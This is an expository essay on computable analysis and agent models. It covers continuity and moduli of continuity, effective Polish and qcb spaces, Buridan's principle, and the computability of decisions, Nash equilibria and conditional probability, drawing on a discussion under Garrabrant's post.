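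Suppose an agent reads its input until the string leaves the tree, then reads one more bit and cooperates if that bit is 1. It eventually acts on every string that a program can generate, but no N limits how many bits it reads. For any N, the tree contains a string of length N. A program can generate that string followed by zeros forever, so the infinite string leaves the tree at some point after the first N bits. Flipping the bit that the agent reads next changes its action but leaves the first N bits the same. The policy is therefore continuous on the strings that programs can generate, but not uniformly continuous.

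*König's lemma and Kleene tree* uses the same tree to show that the computable numbers in an interval are not compact in a computable sense. A computable function on the computable numbers from 0 to 1 can even be unbounded, so it need not be uniformly continuous. To construct such a function, we run all programs that might generate numbers in parallel. Whenever program i has produced a sufficiently accurate approximation, we enclose the approximation in an interval of length 2^(−i−3). The intervals contain every computable number between 0 and 1, but their total length is at most 1/4. Let gₙ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point between 0 and 1 that the first n intervals leave uncovered, and let s(x) = g₁(x)/2 + g₂(x)/4 + g₃(x)/8 + …. Since s is positive at every computable number, a program can compute 1/s(x). But for every n, the first n intervals miss some rational number between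 0 and 1. At that number g₁ to gₙ are all 0, so s is at most 2^(−n) and 1/s is at least 2^n.

Examples like these help explain why the classic book on constructive analysis by Errett Bishop and Douglas Bridges works with uniform continuity on bounded sets instead of continuity. Simmons's last argument cited this practice, and Mennen agreed to look into the reason for it before dismissing the idea. In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists has to show how to construct it. Bishop's version has no assumption that rules out a world in which all numbers are computable, so it cannot be used to prove that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is uniformly continuous, or even bounded. Bishop therefore made uniform continuity part of the definition of a continuous function.

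According to *Intuitionistic Mathematics and Logic* (2020), Brouwer, by contrast, concluded that every function defined on the whole interval from 0 to 1 is uniformly continuous, and Hermann Weyl defended the view that nobody can explain what a continuous function on a bounded interval is without including uniform continuity in the definition. Brouwer's conclusion rests on the fan theorem. In its "decidable" form, the theorem concerns a set of finite bit strings whose membership we can check. If every infinite string has a beginning in the set, then there is a single length within which every infinite string has such a beginning. This principle fails for Kleene's tree if only computable infinite strings count. *Decidable fan theorem and uniform continuity theorem with continuous moduli* (2019) builds on Berger's result that, in constructive mathematics, the decidable fan theorem is equivalent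 to the principle that a continuous function on infinite bit strings is uniformly continuous if the input accuracy it needs also varies continuously from point to point.

An agent model built on compact spaces thus assumes that agents can receive any infinite string as input. Under that assumption, continuity already limits how much of each string they read. If they receive only strings that programs can output, we have to impose the limit separately.

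### From reading to running time

Ker-I Ko and Harvey Friedman introduced a theory of running times for real functions in 1982. They call a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 polynomial-time computable if, for every x, a machine can approximate f(x) to within 2^(−n) in at most p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial such as n² or 5n³. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as the dividing line between feasible and infeasible problems.

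There is an equivalent definition, which *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) and Bacho and colleagues both use in some form. A function is polynomial-time computable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Its modulus μ(n) is at most some polynomial in n.
- A program can compute f(d) to within 2^(−n) for every fraction d whose denominator is a power of 2, in time polynomial in n and the length of d.

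To compute f(x), the machine reads x to μ(n + 1) bits, rounds it to a fraction d, and computes f(d) to within 2^(−n−1), so the total error is at most 2^(−n). Conversely, a machine that runs in polynomial time can read only polynomially many bits, so the modulus is polynomial.

The definition separates how much of the input a program must read from how much calculation it must do, and only the first depends on the modulus. A program can quickly calculate both the square root and h at any given fraction, but only the square root is polynomial-time computable, because h has an exponential modulus. The definition also makes Simmons's reply to Mennen precise, since it combines a modulus with a method for computing values on a dense set.

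Suppose now that an oracle supplies the values f(d), so that calculating them takes no time and only reading does. Bacho and colleagues recall that if f has modulus μ, a machine with a suitable oracle can compute f to within 2^(−n) in time roughly μ(n), up to constant factors in both the time and n. So f has a polynomial modulus exactly when a machine with some oracle can compute it in polynomial time, just as f is continuous exactly when a machine with some oracle can compute it at all. For functions on bit strings, Kawamura and colleagues write that quantitative continuity "basically coincides" with computation in limited time relative to an oracle. However, the oracle can take the place of a very large table. To give the square root to within 2^(−30), a table with evenly spaced entries would need more than 10^18 of them.

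### Observations that contain too much

For a real number, one more bit of accuracy requires reading about one more bit. In Garrabrant's model the agent observes another agent, and if it observes that agent's whole policy, accuracy can require much more reading. The metric entropy η(n) of a compact metric space is, up to rounding, the number of bits needed to specify any of its points to within 2^(−n). Lim and Ziegler give the entropy of infinite bit strings as n and that of the interval from 0 to 1 as n − 1. The space of functions from this interval to itself that never magnify a difference between inputs has entropy of the order of 2^n, since describing such a function to within 2^(−n) means recording how it behaves at about 2^n places. At an accuracy of one millionth, this is on the order of a million bits.

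Kawamura and colleagues prove that, if the names use as few bits as possible, reading about η(μ(n)) bits is enough to compute a function with modulus μ, again with a suitable oracle and up to constant factors. They also cite an earlier lower bound by Kawamura, Florian Steinberg and Ziegler, which shows that on a space with entropy η, some policies that never magnify differences still require about η(n) bits of the observation. They conclude that heavy computation caused by the size of the input space is not a fault of the algorithm.

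One of their examples closely resembles an agent examining another agent. The task is to compute g(t) from a function g of the kind just described and a number t. The error in g(t) is at most the error in g plus the error in t, so the inputs need to be only slightly more accurate than the answer. Yet if the machine receives g as a stream of bits, the number of bits it has to read grows exponentially with n, however we encode g. The value at t may depend on any part of the description, and the machine has to read everything before that part to reach it.

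A machine that can query g does much better. *Complexity Theory for Operators in Analysis* (2013) sets out a framework by Kawamura and Stephen Cook for tasks whose input is a function, which the machine can query at any point. Computing g(t) then takes little more than a single query. An agent that simulates its opponent in one particular situation, instead of reading a full description of the opponent, has the same advantage.

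Queries do not make every task fast. Schröder and Steinberg (2017) prove in *Bounded time computation on metric spaces and Banach spaces* that if an encoding lets a machine compute the distance between two points in time T, the entropy of the space is at most of the order of T², where T also depends on the length of the names. For the functions above, computing distances therefore takes exponential time if the names are short. An agent that could quickly find out what an opponent does in a given case would still be slow to find out how far apart two opponents are over all cases.

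### Smooth functions that are hard to compute

A function can also have a small modulus and be very hard to compute. For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, let the running maximum m(x) be the largest value f takes between 0 and x. Moving from x to a nearby y raises the running maximum only if f exceeds f(x) somewhere between them, and by no more than the largest such excess. The running maximum's modulus is therefore at least as good as f's.

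The running maximum of a function f can be hard to compute even when f itself is easy to compute. Take a logical formula with k yes-or-no variables, reserve a small interval for it, and divide the interval into 2^k pieces, one for each way of setting the variables. Let f have a tiny bump on a piece if that setting makes the formula true, and let f be flat there otherwise. A program can compute f(x) quickly because it only has to test one setting. But the maximum of f on the interval depends on whether any setting makes the formula true. We can reserve an interval for every formula and let f rise between the intervals, so that earlier bumps do not hide later ones. We could then use the running maximum of this one function to determine whether any given formula can be made true.

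NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P is the class of those that a program can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true is the best-known of the hardest problems in NP. If the running maximum of every polynomial-time f were polynomial-time computable, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. Conversely, if P equals NP, a program can find the running maximum by repeatedly asking whether f exceeds a given value at some fraction up to x, and the polynomial modulus guarantees that fractions of polynomial length are enough. Ziegler's lecture slides list this kind of maximisation as "complete" for NP. Even the maximum over the whole interval, a single number, can be hard to compute. Bacho and colleagues link it to a version of NP in which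 the only input is the number of digits wanted, even when f is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order.

The gap between smoothness and difficulty is even larger for integration. If f takes values between 0 and 1, the area under its graph from 0 to x changes by at most as much as x does, so the integral has μ(n) of at most n for every such f. But in the construction with bumps, we can work out from the area over a formula's interval how many settings make the formula true. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, and the class of such counting problems is called #P. Ziegler states that integration preserves polynomial time if and only if every problem in #P has a polynomial-time solution. An agent that has to average over a continuous range of possibilities can face this difficulty even if it can evaluate each possibility quickly.

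Differential equations, which describe quantities whose rate of change depends on their current value and on time, can be harder still to solve. Bacho and colleagues note that solving them corresponds to PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and possibly exponential time, even if the rate of change never varies too sharply with the current value. Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, study linear equations with constant coefficients, which describe systems such as simple electrical circuits. They call an equation trivial if its output is just a fixed combination of the input and its derivatives. They prove that every other equation of this kind can turn a smooth input signal computable in polynomial time into an output that is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P.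 They also prove that the output is never harder than #P. Their results extend to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard model in which a cell adds up incoming current while some of its charge leaks away.

Bacho and colleagues find a similar separation between information and calculation for functions with jumps. They study square-integrable functions, which have no modulus of continuity because their value at a single point has no meaning. In its place, they use the rate at which simpler functions approximate the given one. These can be sums of waves or step functions with equally wide steps, and the two rates are the same up to constant factors. But unless certain counting problems have polynomial-time solutions, the two kinds of approximation lead to different definitions of polynomial time, and neither includes the other. Some functions are then easy to approximate by waves but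 hard to approximate by steps, although both descriptions need about the same number of terms.

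## What does effective Polish structure add?

A program can work with real numbers because it can approximate them by rationals and calculate the distance between any two rationals. The open sets of a topological space determine which functions are continuous, but they need not provide a similar way to represent points as a program's input or output. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Simmons and Mennen therefore both turned to effective Polish spaces, which have approximating points and computable distances between them.

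### A list of points to approximate with

A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. It is separable if it has a dense sequence. A Polish space is a separable topological space whose topology comes from some complete metric. The real line is one example, and the set of numbers greater than 0 and at most 1 is another. The usual distance is not complete on this second space, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … has no limit in it, but another metric with the same open sets is complete.

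An effective Polish space has a complete metric, a fixed dense sequence of points, and a program that computes the distance between any two points in the sequence to any requested accuracy. *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) calls such spaces "computable Polish" and gives as examples the real line, with the rationals as the dense sequence, and the space of infinite bit strings, with the strings that are constant from some bit onwards.

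We can then define names and computable functions as for real numbers, with the listed points in place of the rationals.

Changing the list can change which points are computable, even if the metric stays the same. Take an uncomputable number c and replace each rational q in the list for the real line by q + c. The distance between q + c and r + c is still |q − r|, so the line with this list is again an effective Polish space. Its computable points are now the numbers that differ from c by a computable amount, and 0 is not one of them. Whoever builds a model of agents must likewise choose which agents to list, and this choice affects which other agents count as computable.

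### Policies as points

The continuous functions from the interval [0,1] to the real numbers form an effective Polish space called C[0,1]. The distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values. For x and x², this is 1/4, at x = 1/2. The dense list contains all polynomials with rational coefficients. A program can compute the distance between two of them because the coefficients limit how steep their difference can be. For example, the slope of x − x² stays between −1 and 1, so evaluating it at points 0.001 apart gives its maximum to within 0.0005.

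A name of a function f is a list of polynomials in which the kth stays within 2^(−k) of f on the whole interval. For the policy of cooperating with probability e^(−x) on observing x, the tenth polynomial can be 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + x⁴/24 − x⁵/120 + x⁶/720, whose error is at most 1/5,040. Such a list is the same stored advice that lets a machine with an oracle compute f.

Pauly and Steinberg (2015), in *Comparing representations for function spaces in computable analysis*, recall the computable Weierstrass theorem that f is a computable point of C[0,1] exactly when it is a computable function on [0,1]. If a program lists rational polynomials that approximate f to any required accuracy, another program can evaluate them to find f(x). Conversely, since [0,1] is compact, we can extract a modulus of continuity from any program that computes f. With that modulus, we can confirm that a polynomial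 is close to f everywhere by comparing the two at finitely many points, so a search through the rational polynomials will find a close enough one for each required accuracy.

Effective Polish structure therefore distinguishes Mennen's constant policy, which has an uncomputable value, from a computable one such as the constant function 1/2. Both are points of C[0,1], but only the second is a computable point.

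The structure does not limit running time, however. If we replaced the polynomials with functions whose graphs consist of finitely many line segments with rational endpoints, the same functions would be computable, because a program can approximate each entry of either list by entries of the other. But two segments describe |x − 1/2| exactly, whereas a polynomial that approximates it to within one millionth must have a degree above 100,000. A definition of polynomial time based on such a list therefore depends on which list is used. *Rationally presented metric spaces and complexity* (2025) studies several presentations of C[0,1], including one by polynomials with all their coefficients written out.

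### Two metrics with the same computable functions

Simmons saw the use of distances in names as a reason to prefer uniform continuity to continuity. Mennen objected that the metric can change without affecting what machines can compute. We can make this precise by calling two metrics on a space computably equivalent if a machine can turn any name under either metric into a name of the same point under the other. We can put this translator in front of any machine that computes a function, so both metrics have the same computable functions.

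On the interval (0, 1], we can use the usual distance |x − y| or the reciprocal distance |1/x − 1/y|. The reciprocal distance is complete because it makes the interval an exact copy of the half-line [1, ∞). It is never smaller than the usual distance, so every name under the reciprocal distance is also a name under the usual one. To translate in the other direction, a machine can determine how precise an approximation of x it needs, as it does when computing sin(1/x).

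The function sin(1/x) is computable under both metrics, but it is uniformly continuous only under the reciprocal distance, not the usual one. Taking sines never increases a difference, so if 1/x and 1/y are within 0.01 of each other, sin(1/x) and sin(1/y) are too.

Changing the metric moves the work from applying the function to obtaining the input, without reducing it. Near x = 0.00016, knowing x to within 0.01 in the reciprocal distance means knowing it to within about 0.0000000003 in the usual distance. A modulus of continuity is therefore a good measure of an agent's resources only if equal distances are equally hard for the agent to detect, which the topology does not determine.

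A change of metric can even make any given computable policy f uniformly continuous. If we add |f(x) − f(y)| to the distance between x and y, inputs within 0.01 of each other always have outputs within 0.01 of each other. The new metric is computably equivalent to the old one, because a machine can search the dense list for points that are close to x and have nearly the same value of f. So uniform continuity does not exclude any single computable policy until someone fixes the metric.

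A space's metric can also rule out an effective Polish structure that its topology would allow. *Computable Stone spaces* (2021) considers the interval from 0 to a number ξ. With its usual distances, the interval has such a structure only if a program can list lower bounds that converge to ξ, because the distances between listed points are such bounds. Suppose the nth base-4 digit of ξ is 1 if the nth program runs forever and 0 if it halts. A program can list upper bounds that converge to this ξ by lowering its estimate whenever another program halts. If a program could also list such lower bounds, we could compute ξ and solve the halting problem, so the interval has no effective Polish structure with its usual distances. But stretching the interval to length 1 preserves its topology, and the rationals can then serve as the listed points.

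Changing the topology has a greater effect than replacing the metric with a computably equivalent one. Suppose the only open subsets of [0,1] are the empty set, the whole interval and the sets of all numbers above some bound. A name of x then only has to provide better and better lower bounds for x. The uncomputable real number whose base-4 digits record which programs halt therefore becomes a computable point. *Comparing computability in two topologies* studies more generally how a Polish space and a topology with fewer open sets can have different computable points.

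### Two definitions of an effective metric space

Computable analysis and effective descriptive set theory, which studies how complicated sets of points are to define, use slightly different definitions of effective Polish structure. *A comparison of concepts from computable analysis and effective descriptive set theory* (Gregoriades, Kispéter and Pauly, 2014) examines how they are related. Both require a dense sequence of points. Weihrauch's definition, from computable analysis, also requires a program that can confirm that the distance between two points in the sequence is below or above a given rational number when it is, but the program may run forever if the distance equals that number. Yiannis Moschovakis's definition, from descriptive set theory, requires a program that always decides the comparison, even when they are equal.

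Moschovakis's condition is strictly stronger. Gregoriades and colleagues construct a space with a pair of points for each program. The two points are 1 + 1/s apart if the program halts after s steps, and 1 apart if it runs forever. A machine can find this distance to within 1/k by running the program for k steps, but deciding whether the distance is exactly 1 would solve the halting problem.

The difference disappears if we multiply all distances by a suitable computable number α between 1/2 and 1. A program can list every number that would turn the distance between some two different listed points into a rational number. Cantor's diagonal construction then produces an α that is not among them. After rescaling, no distance between different listed points is rational, so comparing any of these distances with a rational number eventually ends.

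The dense sequence must not repeat points, however, because a distance of 0 stays 0 under any rescaling. A program cannot always tell whether two listed points are equal, so Gregoriades and colleagues remove the repetitions with overlapping tests. In round n, a candidate may join the new list if it is more than 2^(−n−1) away from every point already on that list, and may wait for the next round if it is less than 2^(−n) away from one of them.

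Gregoriades and colleagues also prove that the two definitions give the same computable points, the same computable functions and the same open sets that a program can describe. A model of agents can therefore use whichever definition is more convenient.

### When the policies form a Polish space

The compact-open topology is a common choice for [0,1]^X, the target of Garrabrant's policy map. For each compact set K of inputs and each open set U of outputs, the functions that send all of K into U form an open set, and every other open set is a union of finite intersections of these. If X is the interval [0,1], this is the topology given by the distance used in C[0,1].

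A metric space is locally compact if every point is the centre of a compact closed ball. The real line is locally compact but not compact. Mennen pointed out that [0,1]^X is Polish whenever X is a locally compact Polish space. For the real line, we can define the distance between two policies as half their largest gap on the interval from −1 to 1, plus a quarter of their largest gap from −2 to 2, plus an eighth of their largest gap from −3 to 3, and so on. Two policies that agree from −10 to 10 are less than 0.001 apart, however much they differ elsewhere.

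This construction works because every compact set of real numbers fits inside one of the intervals. *Closed Discrete Selection in the Compact Open Topology* (2018) includes a theorem that, for real-valued functions on a wide class of spaces X, the compact-open topology comes from a metric exactly when X has a countable list of compact subsets such that every compact subset of X lies inside one on the list.

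Some natural spaces of observations are not locally compact. Suppose an agent observes another agent's entire policy on [0,1]. One possible policy is to always cooperate with probability 1/2. For any positive r up to 1/2, we can make a new policy by adding a bump of height r to this one on the interval from 1/2 to 1, another by adding the bump on the interval from 1/4 to 1/2 instead, and so on. The new policies are all at distance r from the original and from each other, so no subsequence of them converges. Every sequence in a compact metric space has a convergent subsequence, so the closed ball of radius r around the original policy is not compact, however small r is.

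Simmons proved that if a Polish space X is not locally compact, the compact-open topology on [0,1]^X is not even first countable. In a first countable space, every point has a countable list of neighbourhoods such that any neighbourhood of the point contains one from the list. Every metric space is first countable, because the balls of radius 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on around a point form such a list.

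To prove this, suppose the policy of never cooperating had such a list N₁, N₂, N₃, …. By the definition of the topology, for each n there is a compact set Kₙ such that Nₙ contains every policy close enough to 0 on Kₙ. Since X is not locally compact, it has a point x around which no closed ball is compact. A closed subset of a compact set is compact, so the closed ball of radius 1/n around x cannot lie inside Kₙ and must contain a point xₙ outside it.

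The points xₙ converge to x, so together with x they form a compact set K. The policies that cooperate with probability below 1/2 on all of K form a neighbourhood of the never-cooperate policy, and this neighbourhood must contain some Nₙ. But some continuous policy is 0 on Kₙ and 1 at xₙ, for example one that increases in proportion to the distance from Kₙ until it reaches 1. This policy belongs to Nₙ but not to the neighbourhood, a contradiction. So no metric produces the compact-open topology on [0,1]^X. *Sequential properties of function spaces with the compact-open topology* (2010) gives the corresponding equivalence for real-valued functions on a Polish space X: the function space is first countable exactly when X is locally compact.

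### Function spaces built from names

Mennen questioned whether the compact-open topology is the right one when X is not locally compact. Ideally, a function f(agent, opponent) would be continuous exactly when the map sending each agent a to its fibre f(a, ·) is continuous. In an example from Schröder, the continuous functions from the real line to itself form a Polish space, but no topology on the real-valued continuous functions on that space makes this equivalence hold.

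Represented spaces avoid this problem by starting with names instead of open sets. A represented space is a set in which every point has at least one infinite sequence of natural numbers as its name, and no sequence names two points. In the function space that Gregoriades and colleagues describe, a name of f consists of an oracle and the number of a machine that computes f with that oracle. A policy's name is therefore its stored advice and a program that uses it. Given this name and a name of x, a single universal machine can compute f(x), whether or not X is locally compact. Every continuous policy on X has such a name, and a policy is computable exactly when a program can generate one of its names.

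The topologies that names define are those of qcb-spaces (quotients of countably based spaces). A space is countably based if every open set is a union of sets from one countable list. The space of name sequences is countably based, and we form the quotient by merging all the names of each point. The quotient may not be countably based, so qcb-spaces can include function spaces that are not first countable.

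In these function spaces, policies fₙ converge to f exactly when fₙ(xₙ) converges to f(x) for every sequence of inputs xₙ that converges to x. Suppose fₙ is 0 on [0,1] except for a narrow bump of height 1 at 1/n. At any fixed input the values tend to 0, but the policies do not converge to the policy of never cooperating, because the inputs 1/n converge to 0 while fₙ(1/n) is always 1. Schröder shows that the resulting topology can have more open sets than the compact-open topology.

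A machine can still work with these spaces even though they lack a countable list of neighbourhoods. *Computable Bases* uses families of tests indexed by the points of a represented space. For a policy f, each test checks whether f sends a compact set K into an open set U. A machine given a name of f can confirm every true statement of this form, and a machine given a procedure that confirms them can recover a name of f.

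Garrabrant asked for a solution "in some convenient category of topological spaces", and the qcb-spaces form such a category. Both versions of the question make sense there and are equivalent, as long as the pairs of agents also have the topology that comes from their names. This topology can have more open sets than the usual one on X × X, which can make more functions f(agent, opponent) continuous. The two topologies are the same when X is Polish, including the locally compact Polish spaces that Simmons ruled out as solutions. However, many qcb-spaces have no metric, so a modulus of continuity in terms of distances cannot be used to measure an agent's resources on them.

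## Which decisions does continuity put beyond a limited agent?

Under a continuous policy, the probability of each action changes gradually with the observation, but many decisions are all or nothing. A driver at a railway crossing either goes ahead of the train or waits. If observations can vary continuously from a case where one action is right to a case where the other is, a continuous agent must take neither action with certainty at some observations in between.

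### Buridan's ass and the electronic arbiter

In a problem named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Leslie Lamport (1984) generalizes the problem in *Buridan's Principle*, claiming that no device can guarantee a discrete decision within a bounded time if its input varies continuously.

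The bales are at 0 and 1, and A(x) is the position after t seconds of an ass that starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If the ass's position depends continuously on where it started, A(x) can't jump from 0 to 1, so it lies strictly between them for a range of starting points. An ass that starts in this range has reached neither bale after t seconds. This is true for every t, so from some starting points the ass starves before it reaches a bale.

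The argument holds however the ass decides. With a rule such as "go left when undecided", the ass must still decide whether it is undecided. Random vibrations prevent anyone from starving the ass on purpose, but they don't solve the problem, because they are as likely to keep it balanced as to push it off balance.

Computers face this problem when they interact with outside devices. A device that needs attention raises a voltage from 0 to 5 volts, and the processor checks the voltage before each instruction. If it checks while the voltage is changing, it may find 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as 0 and others as 1. It hardly matters whether the processor responds now or one instruction later, but it has to do one or the other. A circuit that makes such a choice is called an arbiter.

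Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, analyse an arbiter with two input wires. One pulse arrives on each wire at some time between 0 and 1. The arbiter should output a positive pulse if the first wire's pulse came first and a negative pulse if the second wire's did. If the two arrive almost together, either output is acceptable. The proof has three parts:

1. The output signal depends continuously on the input signals, in the compact-open topology.
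2. We can move gradually from any pair of arrival times to any other.
3. No continuous path leads from the positive to the negative output pulses if every pulse on the path must start before a fixed deadline.

Some pair of arrival times therefore produces neither pulse by the deadline. Without a deadline, the output can change continuously from a positive pulse to a negative one. The positive pulse starts later and later until it never comes, and then a negative pulse appears, very late at first and then earlier. So the arbiter's possible outputs must include a flat signal, which means it never makes a decision.

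The physical conclusion is weaker than the mathematical one. Lamport and Palais can derive continuity for devices described by ordinary differential equations under natural conditions, but know of no comparable general result for partial differential equations. Lamport adds that no experiment could show that an arbiter needs unbounded time, though one can observe that an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond may take milliseconds. The principle rules out a guaranteed decision within a bounded time, but in a well-designed circuit the probability of being undecided after time t falls exponentially with t, so a short extra delay makes failures negligible.

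Circuits can also work around an undecided bit by giving a definite output whenever both ways of settling the bit would lead to the same result. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) cites a proof by Marino that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or even detect an undecided bit. In *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines*, Bund, Leshem and Medina (2026) study how much computation this workaround takes for problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. With k undecided bits there are 2^k cases to check, which is feasible if k grows only logarithmically with input length. For an arbitrary number of undecided bits, the task is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables.

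### Choosing the better of two actions

An agent that maximises utility also makes discrete choices from continuous inputs. Suppose action A has utility u and action B has utility 0. The agent should choose A if u is positive and B if u is negative, and may choose either if u is 0. Its probability of choosing A jumps from 0 to 1 as u passes through 0, whatever the probability is at 0 itself. The utility of the better action is the larger of u and 0, which varies continuously with u. So the agent can compute the value of the better action without always being able to choose that action.

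Allowing any action at a tie doesn't help a machine, even if it may act differently on different names of u. As in the sign test, any choice it makes after reading finitely many zeros is wrong for some other number whose name begins with the same zeros. Letting it output a probability doesn't help either. After reading finitely many zeros, it has committed to a probability above 1/3 or to one below 2/3. The first is wrong for some negative u, which requires 0, and the second is wrong for some positive u, which requires 1. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, describe the difficulty using two real numbers: an algorithm can't always pick a true statement from "the first is not smaller" and "the second is not smaller".

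However, an agent loses little by choosing the worse action near a tie. Suppose u is A's advantage over B. The agent can choose A with probability 1/2 + u/(2δ) when u is between −δ and δ, and choose the better action for certain otherwise. For positive u, the expected loss is u times the probability of choosing B, which peaks at δ/8 when u = δ/2. With δ = 0.08, the expected loss is at most 0.01.

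Any less steep policy does worse. To lose at most 0.01, the agent must choose A with probability at least 3/4 when u is 0.04 and at most 1/4 when u is −0.04. The probability must therefore rise by at least 0.5 as u rises by 0.08, which is the steepness of the policy above. In general, a permitted loss of ε requires a steepness of at least 1/(16ε), so halving the loss takes about one more bit of accuracy in u. In this problem, then, the modulus of continuity does measure how well an agent can choose.

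The comment under Garrabrant's post ruled out perfect play in Matching Pennies for a continuous agent, but the same calculation shows how close such an agent can come. If the opponent plays heads with probability q and the loser pays the winner 1, a player who wants to match expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so the advantage of heads is 4q − 2. The player can always choose tails when q is below 0.48, always choose heads when it is above 0.52, and increase the probability of heads linearly in between. This player loses at most 0.01 per game on average compared with perfect play.

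Perfect play also causes trouble when both players respond to each other. The only consistent pair of probabilities is 1/2 and 1/2, and a player who always chooses heads at a tie never plays 1/2. Two players with the steep continuous policies do reach this pair, because each responds to 1/2 with 1/2. (Reflective oracles instead keep the exact best reply and let the oracle randomise at ties.)

### What it costs to act

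An agent with a continuous policy still has to turn a probability p of choosing A into an action. It can draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and choose A if r is below p. This is again a discrete decision about continuous quantities, and a machine that reads r and p bit by bit can't settle it when they are equal. But that happens with probability 0, and the chance that the machine is still undecided roughly halves with each bit it reads. Randomising therefore lets the agent respond continuously and still act with probability 1, usually after a few bits, though there is no fixed limit on how long it may take.

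*Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that a continuous function from the real line to {yes, no} is constant. Without randomness, a program that can answer both yes and no about a real number must therefore either give no answer on some inputs or sometimes give different answers for the same input.

A sign test that answers only if u differs from 0 is a program of the first kind. Its answers are always right, but it takes longest on the choices that matter least. Whether an agent can tolerate the delay depends on what happens while it waits. Lamport contrasts the railway crossing with a tree in the middle of the road. A driver approaching the tree can stop before hitting it and then take as long as necessary to pick a side.

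A program of the second kind uses an overlapping test, choosing a true statement from "u is above −ε" and "u is below ε". *Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces* (2024) describes how to run two such comparisons in parallel until one succeeds. An agent that acts on the result loses less than ε and can meet a deadline, but its action may depend on which name of u it receives.

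Meeting a deadline for every u doesn't contradict Buridan's principle, because the agent in this model receives a name, which already consists of discrete symbols. The model moves the indecision from the agent to its sensors, which have to make discrete decisions about a continuous quantity to turn a voltage into a number such as 0.49. Lamport mentions this kind of conversion as another source of the problem.

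### Finding an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player uses a strategy, possibly a random one, and no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, studies whether a machine can find one when there are two players with finitely many actions each. The machine receives names of the payoffs, which may be any real numbers, and may output any equilibrium, even different ones for different names of the same game. The task is still discontinuous, so no machine can perform it for all such games, whatever oracle it has.

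Choosing between two actions with utilities u and 0 is already a one-player case. Two-player games introduce a harder task, which Pauly calls robust division. Given numbers a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the task is to output a/b if b is positive and any number if b is 0. A version of Matching Pennies performs this division. The first player wins a from the second if both choose their first action, b − a if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If both amounts are positive, the second player must make the first player indifferent between the two actions, so the second player chooses the second action with probability a/b.

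Suppose the machine's readings show only that a and b are below 0.001. They could be 0.0001 and 0.0003, so that the probability a/b is 1/3, or 0.0003 and 0.0004, so that it is 3/4. If both are 0, more accurate readings never determine the probability. Pauly proves that finding equilibria is exactly as discontinuous as performing finitely many robust divisions. Correlated equilibria, in which the players may act on a shared random signal, are no easier to find.

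Crook and Pauly extend the analysis to any finite number of players and show that the impossibility depends on games having several equilibria. If a game is known to have only one equilibrium, a machine can compute it. They also examine randomised algorithms. One kind guesses, then stops and reports an error if the guess is wrong. It succeeds with positive probability, but no program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the payoffs. Another kind has a known lower bound that depends only on the size of the game, but after a wrong guess it may stop producing output, and an observer can't tell whether more will come.

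Much of this difficulty comes from asking for an exact equilibrium. An algorithm can find an equilibrium when the payoffs are integers, and hence when they are fractions. If a machine knows the payoffs to within η, it can round them to fractions and solve the rounded game. In the original game, no player can then gain more than 2η by deviating. In the example with payoffs below 0.001, a player who chooses the wrong probability can lose only a tiny amount. However, two players who read different names of the same payoffs may round them differently and prepare for different equilibria.

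Finding an equilibrium remains hard even with rounding. For two players and integer payoffs, the problem is PPAD-complete, so it is among the hardest in the class PPAD, and computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm for it. Finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-complete if the amount a player could still gain by switching strategies must be small enough relative to the size of the game. The obstacle in these cases is running time rather than continuity.

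Continuity is equally irrelevant to a three-round game that Michael Rabin described in 1957. The moves are whole numbers, and a program can always determine who won. The second player has a winning strategy, but no program can carry one out. Since whole numbers are separate from one another, every strategy in this game is continuous. Crook and Pauly also mention a computable strategy for the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to which no computable strategy is a best response.

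### Learning from an exact observation

Before choosing an action, an agent may have to update its beliefs. If an observation has positive probability, the conditional probability of an event given that observation is the probability that the event and the observation both occur, divided by the probability of the observation. But a quantity that varies continuously usually has probability 0 of taking any exact value, so the ratio becomes 0/0. Probability theory has a more general definition for this case, but it does not provide a way to calculate the conditional probability.

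*On the computability of conditional probability*, by Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy, examines how computing a conditional probability can fail. Suppose someone flips a fair coin. After heads, they pick a fraction between 0 and 1 at random, with every fraction having a positive probability. After tails, they draw a number uniformly from the whole interval. Given the result x, the probability of heads is 1 if x is a fraction and 0 if it is irrational. This function is discontinuous everywhere, so a machine that reads approximations of x can't compute it, even with an oracle.

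Their main theorem excludes this explanation. It states that there are two random numbers W and Y between 0 and 1 with these properties:

- A program can generate both from coin flips, with probability one.
- The conditional distribution of Y given W is continuous on a set of observations that has probability one.
- No program computes this conditional distribution on any set of observations that has probability one.

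The construction picks a program at random: program 0 with probability 4/5, program 1 with probability 4/25, program 2 with probability 4/125, and so on. It then runs the program, writing one bit of a number x at each step. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that the bit written when the program halts is 0 with probability 2/3. Generating x is easy because it only requires running the chosen program one step at a time.

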